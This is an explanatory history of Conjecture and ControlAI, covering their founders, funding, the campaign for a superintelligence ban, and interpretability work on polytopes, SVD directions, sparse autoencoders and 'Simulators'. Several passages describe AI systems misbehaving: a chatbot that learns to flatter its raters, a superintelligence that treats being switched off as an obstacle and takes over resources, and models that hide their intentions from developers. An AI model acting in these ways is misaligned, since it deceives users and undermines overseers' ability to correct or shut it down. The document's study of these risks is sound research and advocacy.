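# Conjecture, ControlAI and the move from alignment research to campaigning for a ban on superintelligence

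## The two organisations, their people and what a superintelligence ban means

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture, a London company, in March 2022 to do research on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. In its founding announcement, Conjecture (2022) described its primary goal as alignment research informed by "the ultimate problem of aligning superintelligence". Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks, and ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prohibit it. In March 2026 Leahy, who had run Conjecture from the start, announced that the company was winding down and that he was joining ControlAI as its US director.

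### Alignment, superintelligence and extinction risk

A chatbot can show what alignment means in practice. A developer who wants truthful answers might train the model on ratings from human readers. If the readers tend to reward confident flattery, the model learns to flatter them instead of informing them. The developer can notice this fault and retrain the chatbot. Alignment researchers worry about the same gap between intended and learned goals in a system that acts on its own and can resist correction. Leahy doubted early on that training on human ratings would close the gap. In 2023 he compared such training to putting a smiling mask on a system whose thinking stays alien underneath.

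Conjecture's *Our Story* compares the company's priorities to those of the Wright brothers, who worked on steering and safe landing before the motor. In this comparison, large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, are the engines, and Conjecture meant to build the aircraft around them.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. A single system would qualify if it could learn bookkeeping, contract law and laboratory planning as well as a capable new employee. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not AGI, because it can only play chess.

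Superintelligence lies beyond that, and definitions vary. The organisers of the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a public call for a ban, describe AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* defines it by power: AI "more powerful than any individual, any company, or any nation". A system that could out-research every laboratory and out-negotiate every diplomat, but sat on an isolated machine with no money or allies, would already meet the organisers' definition. It would arguably meet ControlAI's only once it could put those abilities to use. A legislature that wanted to prohibit superintelligence would have to decide whether to measure a system's abilities or the effects it could have with them in its actual circumstances.

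Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans. In a typical scenario, a superintelligent system pursues a goal that its makers did not intend, treats being switched off as an obstacle, and takes over the energy and land that people need to live. The system need not be hostile to people. ControlAI argues that nobody knows how to contain or control such a system, that one could arrive before 2030, and that developing one anywhere could cause human extinction. The argument depends on the short timeline as well as the lack of a control method, because researchers might find a method in time if superintelligence were a century away.

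Leahy held a similar view in 2022. He thought researchers could solve alignment given a hundred years, but mostly doubted they could do it in five with so few people working on it. When a reader asked that April what would keep Conjecture honest if it were first to build an aligned AGI, he answered that any organisation reaching that position would be a "top .1% scenario". This was a remark in an online discussion and hardly a calibrated forecast, but it shows that he was already pessimistic about the technical problem when the company opened. A later loss of hope therefore cannot by itself explain the move to campaigning.

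### EleutherAI and the founders of Conjecture

Leahy and Black came to the company from EleutherAI, an online collective that they founded with Leo Gao in July 2020. Its first aim was to build a public copy of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had just unveiled and kept under its own control. Leahy, a German-American programmer, had already built a setup in his dormitory room as a student in 2019 to train a model like GPT-3's predecessor.

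EleutherAI's light-hearted history of its first year (2021) traces the project to a half-joking exchange on the chat platform Discord. Leahy still had access to Google's specialised AI chips from his earlier attempt, and the participants had little else to do at the height of the pandemic. They assembled the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and in March 2021 released two GPT-Neo models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Black worked on the code and announced the release. GPT-J followed in June with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022 with 20 billion, well short of GPT-3's 175 billion.

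The EleutherAI members who went on to found Conjecture, a safety company, had earlier given away powerful models, but by their own account they had not changed their minds. EleutherAI's members wrote in 2021 that safety research had always been a primary motivation, because outsiders could not study the risks of systems that companies kept private. They argued that for-profit firms had "explicit incentives to downplay risks and discourage security probing". Leahy added that most of the danger came from people knowing that such models were possible, which OpenAI had made public by publishing its GPT-3 paper. On that view, a smaller open copy did little further harm and gave researchers something to examine.

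Critics in the alignment field replied that EleutherAI had drawn attention to large models and sped up their development. Leahy granted that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he did not think it was. He pointed to interpretability studies (attempts to work out what a network computes from its internal workings) that had relied on it. He also said that four of the five core members who changed jobs as a direct result of EleutherAI went into alignment. This is his own count of a tiny group, but it fits what members wrote at the time. Shivanshu Purohit, an engineer, recalled in the 2021 history that the group's general focus on alignment had led him to take up AI safety for the first time.

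Gabriel Alfour, the third founder of Conjecture, developed a programming language after university and founded a French cryptocurrency consultancy, according to a guest biography in Ivy.fm's *Podcasts about eleutherai*. He expected AI to speed up technological progress, but using GPT-3 made him increasingly worried about catastrophe, and he joined EleutherAI, where he met Leahy.

The immediate reason for starting a company was that Leahy could not get his research finished at EleutherAI as the pandemic eased and people went back to jobs and social lives. EleutherAI ran on volunteers, who liked the interesting problems but tended to leave dull ones, such as fixing bugs and scraping data, undone. In late 2021 Nat Friedman, then chief executive of the code-hosting company GitHub, offered EleutherAI help and asked Leahy whether he had thought of starting a business. EleutherAI's *The View from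 30,000 Feet* describes how the group itself later became an institute funded by donations and grants, with Leahy on the board.

### A company with investors and a non-profit with donors

Conjecture took money from venture investors, who buy shares in young companies in the hope of a large return. They included Friedman; Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments firm Stripe; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture's founders kept complete control. They argued that a for-profit that sold products could raise money quickly, choose investors who supported its mission and offer researchers years of security.

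The day after the announcement, Adam Shimi (2022) invited questions from readers of LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears, in *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*. Leahy answered most of them. He wrote that the company had wanted an investment of about eight digits, which charitable funders rarely gave to an unproven team. In his experience, they also attached more conditions than Silicon Valley investors did. He presented the corporate form as a response to the funding then available, and said the strategy would have changed if donors had contracted Conjecture for $200 million a year of alignment work.

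Ethan Perez, an alignment researcher, objected that products take a lot of work to build and that profitable ones are especially likely to speed up a race between developers. Leahy replied that separate teams would build business software on top of the company's models, so alignment staff would lose little time to it. He also said AI was advancing so fast that Conjecture could sell useful products merely by keeping up, which assumed that a small company could afford to do so. Another reader noticed that Conjecture's website called it an "artificial general intelligence company" and asked how rivals could tell that it was not competing with them. Leahy called the wording overzealous and promised to change it, but admitted that he knew of no reliable way to prove the company's restraint to others.

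Within a year of EleutherAI's warning about the incentives of for-profit firms, two of its founders were running a for-profit firm. They relied on their control of the shares to protect the research from investors. That could work, but the company still needed revenue or further investment to pay for the research.

ControlAI's *About Us* describes the British organisation as a private company limited by guarantee, which means it has no shareholders and its members pledge a fixed sum towards its debts. In the United States it is a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that can lobby far more freely than a charity but whose donors generally get no tax deduction. The German parliament's public register of lobbying organisations lists donations as ControlAI's main source of funds for February to December 2025. This model doesn't oblige ControlAI to sell AI products or keep pace with the leading developers,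 but it does give ControlAI an incentive to keep persuading donors that the danger is real and that its campaign works.

Accounts differ on whether Leahy's role at ControlAI before 2026 was co-founder or adviser. ControlAI's own pages suggest he was an adviser. The team list on *About Us*, which evidently predates his appointment, gives Andrea Miotti as "Founder & CEO" and does not include Leahy, and ControlAI's biography page, *Andrea Miotti*, also calls Miotti "the founder". When Leahy announced his move, he described himself as a former adviser.

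The two organisations had shared people for some time before that. Alfour advised ControlAI while at Conjecture. Shimi, who joined Conjecture early to run an incubator for independent alignment researchers, appears on ControlAI's team list as a policy researcher. In 2024, Leahy, Alfour, Shimi and Miotti co-wrote *The Compendium*, a long argument about the dangers of the race to AGI, with one other person.

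### A ban, a pause and ordinary regulation

A superintelligence ban is a legal prohibition, by national law or treaty, on developing superintelligence, while less capable AI stays lawful. The best-known short call for one is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that would last until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

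The same institute had organised an open letter in March 2023, which Leahy signed, asking AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The pause would have applied to the next generation of ordinary models, and work might have resumed afterwards. The 2025 text calls for a ban, with no end date, on a kind of system that the signatories think nobody should yet build.

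The line between a ban and a pause is blurry, since a ban with conditions for lifting it can also be called a long pause. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the statement as a call for a "moratorium", but one signatory insisted in Asia Times that it was a call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause sought in 2023. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands, wants to halt the building of more powerful general systems at least until people know how to build them safely. Like a ban, this halt would have no fixed end date, but it would cover far more than superintelligence.

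Under ordinary regulation, each company can earn approval for its own products. An aircraft maker that meets the safety standards may sell its aircraft, and a comparable AI law might require a developer to test a model before release and report accidents afterwards. Under the statement, no company could earn approval for a superintelligence this way, because the two conditions concern scientific opinion and the wishes of the public, which no single product can satisfy. Medical software or a translation system would remain legal as long as it fell short of superintelligence. The organisers open their explanatory paragraph by saying that AI tools may bring "unprecedented health and prosperity".

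ControlAI's wording is stricter. On its website, it calls on people to prevent superintelligent AI "from being created by anyone, anywhere", and the appeal includes no conditions for a later reversal. The two positions support the same law today, but would diverge if scientists came to agree that they could control such a system.

The statement drew unusually broad support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon alongside Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI. The Center for AI Safety counted over 50,000 signatures, and the Future of Life Institute later reported almost 65,000, including eight Nobel laureates and some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The list is good evidence that people with little else in common will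 endorse a ban in principle, but much weaker evidence that they would agree on a treaty, since the text leaves open who would judge the scientific consensus, how anyone would measure public support and which authority would enforce the ban.

A ban on developing superintelligence is difficult to enforce because it has to take effect before any superintelligence exists, when inspectors have no finished system to test. They would need an earlier warning sign that they could measure, and one candidate is a compute threshold, a legal limit on the amount of computation used to train or run an AI system. Officials can estimate that amount in advance from the chips and the time involved. But better training methods can let a developer reach the same ability with less computation, so a limit that works one year may be too loose the next.

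## Conjecture as an interpretability lab in 2022

### The launch and the objections to it

When Conjecture announced itself in April 2022, it said it aimed to greatly expand alignment research. The next day, in Adam Shimi's question thread, Leahy said he hoped that within five years the company would be able to use a billion dollars to create many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing its own approach.

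The founders counted on the company's for-profit structure to raise money on that scale. Besides the investors named above, their backers included Daniel Gross, a technology investor, and Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of the Tezos blockchain. Leahy held the only board seat, and the founders had a supermajority of the voting shares. He said the investors cared more about progress than early profit, so the company could spend its first months on research and infrastructure before trying out products.

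Conjecture also promised to train and study advanced models "without pushing the capabilities frontier", meaning it would not try to extend what the best AI systems could do. Leahy gave several reasons for training its own models, although Redwood Research, an alignment non-profit, seemed to manage with public ones. Conjecture could test a technique on models of different sizes. Some behaviour might appear only in models near the frontier, most of which their owners kept private, and near-frontier models would also help with products. The promise therefore allowed Conjecture to follow close behind the leading developers, and outsiders had no good way to check how close it came.

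Ethan Perez asked why the founders had not joined an organisation that already had the computing infrastructure. Leahy replied that their ideas differed too much from those of other groups, and that newcomers to a lab could hardly ask for a team to pursue such ideas.

Perez also worried that Conjecture's policy of not disclosing its research or releasing its models by default could make it harder for alignment researchers to learn from one another. Other readers noticed the contrast with EleutherAI, which had given its models away. Leahy answered that EleutherAI had never released everything, and that an open community of volunteers had found it hard to contain risky findings. Nobody can take back a published idea, so he wanted Conjecture to decide on each release deliberately. He thought some interpretability work would almost certainly turn up dangerous knowledge, such as ways to train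 models more efficiently.

Within a day, the policy limited Leahy's answer to a question about the research. Charlie Steiner asked whether interpretability tools built for current models would extend to more general decision-making systems. Leahy expected that they would, but said that explaining why might be hazardous and that he first wanted to put the explanation through an internal review. Another reader later asked what the review had decided and got no reply in the thread, so outsiders could not check part of the case for Conjecture's main technical approach.

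### More features than neurons

A neural network processes an input in layers of simple units called neurons. For each input, every neuron produces a number called its activation. Interpretability would be much easier if each neuron stood for one recognisable thing.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) show a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT-2 medium, responds to commas in lists and to adjectives such as "small" and "tired".

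A leading explanation, which researchers at Anthropic developed in 2022, is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether a sentence is about music. Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three features. It can give "dogs" the direction (1, 0), so that only the first neuron fires, and "cars" the direction (0, 1), so that only the second does. "Music" can then take the direction (0.6, 0.8), which uses both. The first neuron therefore responds to both dogs and music, though the two are unrelated.

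The drawback is interference, because a sentence about music looks slightly like one about dogs and cars. A network can tolerate this if few features are active at once, and most features are plausibly rare. Little text, for example, is about dogs, cars and music at the same time.

### The polytope lens

Black and ten co-authors, including Leahy and Alfour, doubted that directions alone could explain a network. If direction alone determines meaning, multiplying all the activations in a layer by the same number should strengthen the signal without changing what it means. When the researchers scaled up the activations that a picture of a cougar produced in InceptionV1, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

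The cause is how neurons switch on and off. In many networks, a neuron passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. Each neuron therefore splits the space of possible inputs in two with a flat boundary. Two neurons can split it into four regions, and the number of regions grows exponentially as neurons are added. These regions are polytopes, shapes with flat sides. Within a polytope, the same neurons are on, so the whole network multiplies every input by the same constants and adds the same constants.

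Each polytope has a spline code, with a 1 for every neuron that is on and a 0 for every one that is off. The codes 10110 and 10100 differ in one neuron, so their polytopes usually transform an input in similar ways. Black and colleagues proposed that a group of neighbouring polytopes might be a better unit of meaning than a neuron or a direction.

They tested the idea on InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small. If it was right, inputs in nearby polytopes should have similar meanings. The team grouped inputs by their spline codes with a standard clustering program and found that many groups had a clear theme, such as different terms for patients in medical trials. Clustering the raw activations gave similar results, with groups for kinds of animal, strings of DNA and particular emotions. However, most of the directions the team found in GPT-2 small using non-negative matrix factorisation also had a single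 meaning, which favours the simpler theory that the polytope lens was meant to improve on.

Another experiment measured the number of polytope boundaries between two images' activations, relative to the distance between those activations. In InceptionV1, boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant, grew in later layers, and was absent in an untrained network.

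The scaling problem, which had motivated the work, proved harder. The researchers expected the classification to change where an activation crossed a dense band of boundaries. When they shrank the activations towards zero, they found such a band. When they scaled them up, however, the classification often changed where boundaries were sparse. They wrote that they were "not sure" whether the added complexity was worth it. The polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, but Black and colleagues had no way to break that description into features that a person could understand one at a time.

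### Directions in the weight matrices

Another Conjecture study looked for directions in a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A researcher can examine weights without running the model, unlike activations, which change with every input.

The method was singular value decomposition, or SVD, which rewrites a matrix M as a sum of simple parts:

M = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how strongly the input points along a direction v, multiplies that strength by s and outputs the result along a direction u. The parts with the largest s have the greatest effect. If a matrix multiplies the first of two inputs by 10 and leaves the second unchanged, its singular values are 10 and 1, and the two inputs are its singular directions.

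Conjecture's researchers decomposed matrices in GPT-2 medium, a transformer (the standard design for language models) with 24 blocks, into directions. They used the model's vocabulary table to list the words most closely aligned with each direction. In one component of a late block, separate directions matched words for writing, for recordings and for social media. The same procedure on random matrices gave no meaningful lists.

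To measure how common such lists were, the researchers labelled 960 directions by hand, which took about six hours. They then used GPT-3 to generate a theme for each list in three sizes of GPT-2, and a second prompt to check it. The share of directions with a recognisable theme often rose from 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in later ones. These figures are probably somewhat high, since the researchers found that GPT-3 tended to generate themes even for meaningless lists and that the check only partly corrected this.

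They also tried to edit the model by removing one direction at a time, subtracting its part, s·u·vᵀ, from the matrix. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing a direction associated with fire lowered that word's probability much more than removing other directions did. But a single removal rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many parts of the network contribute to the same output.

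Readers found two mathematical weaknesses. If two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise can mix their directions, so the individual word lists may not be stable. SVD also cannot return more directions than the matrix has dimensions, which is a more serious problem for superposition. A model with 768 dimensions might represent 10,000 features, but SVD would return at most 768 candidates.

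### How a sparse autoencoder separates features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, used a method without that limit. An autoencoder is a small neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Theirs took a list of activations from another network, y, and turned it into a longer list, c, with one entry for each candidate feature. It then rebuilt the activations from c:

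c = ReLU(Wy + b)

z = Dc

Here z is the reconstruction, and training sets the numbers in W, b and D. Each column of D is the direction of one candidate feature, and the full set of columns is the "dictionary". Training tries to minimise a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖y − z‖² + α(|c₁| + |c₂| + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages using many features at once, and α sets its strength.

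The example with two neurons shows why the penalty helps. Suppose the activations are (3, 4). An autoencoder could reconstruct them exactly as 3 units of "dogs" plus 4 of "cars", or as 5 units of "music", since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). If α is 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for dogs and cars and 0.5 for music alone, so training favours music. The researchers fixed the length of every dictionary direction at 1 because the autoencoder could otherwise have reduced the penalty by shrinking the entries of c and lengthening the directions.

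The penalty also tends to make the autoencoder underestimate how strongly a feature is present. A reader of the report gave the example of an autoencoder with one feature that has to reproduce the number 2, where the loss is (x − 2)² + x. An exact answer gives a loss of 2, but x = 1.5 gives a loss of only 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75.

Sharkey and his co-authors first tested the method on artificial data whose true features they knew. According to *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), a guide to the report, they drew 512 random feature directions in a 256-dimensional space and made about 15 million artificial activations, each mixing around five features. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. The researchers scored the result by matching each true feature with the most similar direction in the dictionary and averaging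 the similarities, so a perfect recovery scored 1.

The autoencoder recovered the features almost completely for penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3. It also worked when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary, which is useful because nobody knows in advance how many features a real model has. But when the penalty was too small, it could reproduce the activations well and still learn the wrong features, so a low reconstruction error is poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses.

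The team then trained a six-layer language model with 31 million parameters on Wikipedia text and applied the method to its activations, which again had 256 dimensions. They had no list of true features to compare against, so they relied on indirect signs from the artificial data. One sign was that an oversized dictionary contained entries that never became active. In the language model, even the largest dictionary had no such entries, which hinted at more than 100,000 features, or about 400 per dimension. The other signs did not match the artificial data well either.

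Sharkey and colleagues presented the number as very weak evidence, but it worried them. If it was right, extracting the features of a leading model might cost more than training the model. They thought it might be better to build models without superposition. Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many readers took it too seriously. He also strongly suspected that the team had not trained the autoencoders for long enough. A small follow-up in April 2023, on a much smaller model, produced results that looked considerably more like those from the artificial data.

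### Language models as simulators

Conjecture's best-known conceptual work was *Simulators* (2022), by janus, a pseudonymous researcher at the company. Writers on alignment had mostly imagined a powerful AI as an agent that pursues a goal, though they had also discussed oracles that answer questions, genies that carry out orders, and tools. *Simulators* argued that a language model like GPT-3 fits none of these categories.

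A GPT model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in existing text. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. janus called the model a simulator and the characters and processes in its text simulacra, comparing the model to the laws of physics, which govern both a person and a falling rock but do not have the person's goals. Likewise, a model that continues a dialogue between a chess champion and a beginner has to predict the beginner's bad moves as well as the champion's good ones, so getting better at prediction does not make it play better in both roles.

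On this account, such a model is an unreliable oracle because its training rewards likely continuations, and when the writer of a text is probably mistaken, the likely continuation is a mistake. Tests are also harder to interpret, because a poor answer may show only that the prompt led the model to imitate someone who would answer poorly.

janus argued that training a model to predict text does not reward behaviour that someone might fear from it, such as trying to make the world more predictable or resisting being switched off so that it could go on predicting. During this training, the model never acts on its own predictions or sees any consequences from them. The argument does not extend to the simulacra, because a good predictor can simulate agents with any goal, including dangerous ones.

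The argument applies only to models trained purely by prediction. Developers now usually follow that training by rewarding a model for the results of its outputs, and the more they do this, the less reassuring the argument is. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* brought the idea to a wider audience. One critic complained that calling an output a simulacrum does not explain why the model produced it. The original essay offered a vocabulary and some useful warnings about prompts, but no experiment that could have shown it to be wrong.

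### Secrecy rules and the Refine incubator

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* turned the promise of non-disclosure into rules. The company defined an infohazard as information that could bring AGI closer by helping others build more capable systems. The policy was based on a calculation that if 30 people each have a 95% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. At 99% each, it is only 74%.

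The policy classed each project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list could know about a secret project. Staff could discuss a private project with named groups, which could include other alignment organisations, and a public one with anybody. Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had access to everything. A secret project could become private only if he and every member of the project agreed, and publication also required strong support from trusted outsiders. Anyone, including executives, who leaked on purpose would lose their job.

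Readers welcomed the attempt but saw practical problems. A busy coordinator could hold up research for months. Because relaxing the rules on a secret required unanimity, it became harder as more people learned the secret, even though widely known secrets are the least likely to be kept. By November, as far as Conjecture knew, one other organisation had privately adopted a similar policy and none had done so publicly. A company can slow the field only a little by withholding its best ideas if its competitors publish theirs.

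Shimi's incubator, Refine, was much more open. Its researchers could work on whatever they thought useful for alignment, even if it had no link to Conjecture's products. Shimi hoped they would produce research programmes unlike the existing ones, and warned that experience in the field could be a handicap if it came with fixed ideas. Five people took part in the first round and published their progress online.

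Most of them valued Refine mainly as an introduction to the field and its hard problems, but it did not produce the radically different research programmes Shimi had wanted. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he said there would be no further rounds in the foreseeable future. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (2023), an outside assessment, also concluded that Refine had missed its goals. Someone who had discussed Refine with Shimi thought he judged it too harshly, because even a well-run programme will seldom produce a wholly new direction, and a useful variation on existing work is a more realistic result.

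### The founders' review after eight months

On 23 November 2022, the founders and their colleague Chris Scammell published *Conjecture: a retrospective after 8 months of work*. They wrote that most of the company's efforts had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem" (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022).

The founders reviewed each project. In their view, the polytope paper had offered a new perspective, but its practical use was "negligible", and the team had spent too long polishing it. "Simulators" was popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about language models had not found it helpful, and it had taken months of work. The company's philosophical research had mostly described how hard alignment was. Its engineers had built good infrastructure for running large models, which the founders saw as a means to progress rather than progress itself.

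Leahy and colleagues also thought they had handled money badly. They had spent a lot of senior staff time approaching the usual funders of alignment research, and for some months had shaped their research to impress those funders. In hindsight, they would have built products earlier and put more effort into venture capital. Funding for alignment had been tight even before "recent events", evidently the collapse of FTX, which had filed for bankruptcy twelve days earlier. Conjecture was now starting a separate product brand, Lemma Labs, which it said would not take resources from research.

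People who replied were more positive about the team than about its plan. Ben Pace, one of the organisers of LessWrong, said the team had turned out more competent and more focused on alignment than he had expected. But he feared that products could be "the beginning of the end", since a company might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become clearly profitable. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, praised the review's candour and agreed that Conjecture had not yet reached the core of the alignment problem.

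The founders initially doubted that coordination, meaning getting AI researchers and organisations to act together on safety, was feasible. Eight months later, they were encouraged by how willing other alignment groups were to cooperate. They also noted that many machine-learning researchers had never heard a strong technical argument for taking alignment seriously, and hoped that repeated conversations might persuade some of them. Persuasion had become part of the company's work before its research programme ended, though this was hardly a turn to politics, since the founders still described their aim as solving alignment.

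Pace and Nanda disagreed about how such persuasion should work. Pace had the impression that Conjecture wanted everyone to get along, and argued that people who believe a lab may be endangering civilisation must be free to tell the lab that. Nanda thought that being completely frank could destroy useful cooperation, and that a person can hold clear beliefs without voicing all of them.

### What became of sparse autoencoders

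The founders had said that their research had produced no new way to make neural networks more interpretable. About three weeks later, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published the report on sparse autoencoders, which became the company's most influential technical work. The company had promised in the review to publish faster and in rougher form, and the report was an early result of that change. The three researchers called it preliminary and released it so that others could build on it.

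Others soon did, with little further help from the company. By June 2023 all three authors had left, and Conjecture had not released the code. *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023) reproduced the results on artificial data and released new code. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), a project that Sharkey supervised, applied the method to real models. In the paper's tests, the features were easier to interpret on average than neurons or the output of other decomposition methods, and changing some of them altered the model's output in predictable ways.

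Anthropic's researchers obtained similar results in 2023 with a one-layer transformer. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to about 131,000 features. Sharkey estimated that the Conjecture report had brought this line of research forward by between a few days and four months. He was judging his own work, but the estimate is modest and seems plausible. Anthropic had posed the problem of superposition and had people working on the same solution, so the field would probably have developed sparse autoencoders without Conjecture.

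*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) also applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, the image model from the polytope study. They revealed curve detectors that researchers had missed when examining single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. These results came from treating features as directions, and they are the kind of practical gain that the founders had found lacking in the polytope lens.

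Later studies found serious weaknesses. As a dictionary grows, a broad feature such as mathematics tends to split into narrower ones such as algebra and geometry. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) showed that this splitting is unreliable. For example, a feature that seems to detect words beginning with S may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for that word has absorbed its role. A safety team that relied on a feature to detect deception could miss cases for the same reason.

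*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) applied the method to transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing. An automated test rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. So a feature that looks meaningful to a person may reflect patterns in the text or the method, and is little evidence by itself of what the model has learned. Experiments that change a feature and observe the effect on the output, like those of Huben and colleagues, are better evidence. Sharkey suspected that the features were too fine-grained to match the units a network computes with.

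Sparse autoencoders nevertheless remained in common use in 2026. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) lists them among the auxiliary models that interpretability research commonly relies on, but criticizes the computing power they require and the errors they introduce. It proposes decomposing the weight matrices directly, much as Conjecture's researchers had done with GPT-2. The software library TransformerLens includes a tool for that kind of analysis. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses singular directions to separate several computations within a single part of a transformer.

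Researchers have also pursued the alternative that Sharkey and his co-authors raised at the end of their report, which was to build models that are easier to interpret from the start. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) studies transformers in which most connections between neurons are absent, and tests whether people can understand the remaining weights one by one.

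## Cognitive emulation and the end of Conjecture, 2023 to 2026

### Leahy's case against interpretability

In March 2023, three months after Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders, Leahy gave a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on why such research might do little to make AGI safe. He summarised it that August in *Barriers to Mechanistic Interpretability for AGI Safety* (Leahy, 2023). He argued that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reconstruct a network's computations piece by piece, would probably be dangerous on balance unless the field changed how it worked. He gave one technical reason and one political one.

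The technical reason was that an AGI would do part of its thinking outside its own network. For example, an agent that runs a small business might keep its plans in a shared document. If a customer edited the document, the agent would act differently even if its weights stayed the same. A researcher who understood every weight would still have to know what the document contained and how the agent would react to it. Leahy added that an AGI would learn as it worked and reason about its own thinking, so the researcher would also need a theory of that learning and reasoning.

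People who discussed the post disagreed about how far an AGI would depend on its surroundings. One thought it would avoid external memory, because fetching data is slow, and would improve its own network instead. Another strongly disagreed, but accepted that the argument depended on this point and that he might be wrong. Somebody else pointed out that AI systems could already write and run their own software and call on systems that other companies controlled. *The limited upside of interpretability* makes the related argument that the most efficient way to predict a complex agent is generally to run it in the exact environment where it will work, though coarser models may still give useful predictions.

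These arguments show that interpretability alone cannot guarantee an AGI's behaviour, but a partial tool could still be valuable. For example, developers would benefit from learning that a model was hiding its intentions, even if they could not predict what it would do next. An agent's plans may also be easier to read in a shared document than in a network's activations, provided the agent writes down what it actually relies on.

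Leahy's political reason was that most interpretability results would make AI more capable without making it better controlled. Suppose researchers find one fault that makes a model lose track of long calculations and another that makes it mislead users. The developer can fix the first and sell a better product, but the second might require a delay, and Leahy thought institutions had neither the structure nor the incentives to accept that kind of control. He called the work of Chris Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant but extremely early, and he believed that for the moment it did more to make Anthropic look responsible than to reduce extinction risk.

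In his short post, Leahy gave no example of an interpretability result that had sped up AI development, so this part of his argument rests on a plausible reading of companies' incentives. He also wrote that much of his view followed from the lack of coordination in the field. If a law obliged developers to act on what researchers found, his objection would be much weaker. One reader suggested sharing results only within a screened network of safety researchers, but acknowledged that members might later take jobs with the companies the network was meant to exclude.

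Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, replied that he had come to similar conclusions, but he stayed in the field. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reviewed the problems the field still had to solve, and its many co-authors included Casper and researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### Limits instead of good intentions

Conjecture had started to change direction in November 2022, before Leahy's talk. It announced its new research programme in *Cognitive Emulation* on 25 February 2023. Cognitive emulation, or CoEm, aimed to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs".

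Developers could leave an aligned AGI to work unsupervised, while a bounded system is one whose developers know in advance what it can and cannot do. A pocket calculator, for example, does not share its owner's goals, but this is not a problem because everyone knows the limits of what it can do. Conjecture thought that a system's limits would be far simpler to establish than its goals, and that a bounded system would be a useful step towards full alignment.

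The main obstacle was what Conjecture called "Magic", meaning computation that works without anyone knowing why. Users of GPT-3 kept finding new abilities long after its release. Making such a model larger increases both its abilities and its Magic, and the developer cannot tell when a harmless system is about to become dangerous. Conjecture wanted to use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it remained. It followed the example of the programming language Rust, which normally prevents unsafe uses of memory and requires programmers to mark any code that bypasses these checks with the word "unsafe".

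Cognitive emulation was meant to copy human thought processes, not the brain's physical workings. A digital copy of a trusted person's brain might be safe because the person was, but it would still be a black box. Conjecture would accept either a neural network or ordinary code for a given step, as long as it gave the same result as human reasoning and did nothing else without being noticed.

Conjecture chose to emulate human thinking because societies have long experience of it. Laws and workplaces are designed for people with roughly human abilities, and an AGI's abilities might be different. Conjecture therefore proposed as a test that an organisation should keep working much as before if CoEm systems replaced its people. It also hoped to keep the human ability to take on many different tasks, while leaving out most emotions and desires.

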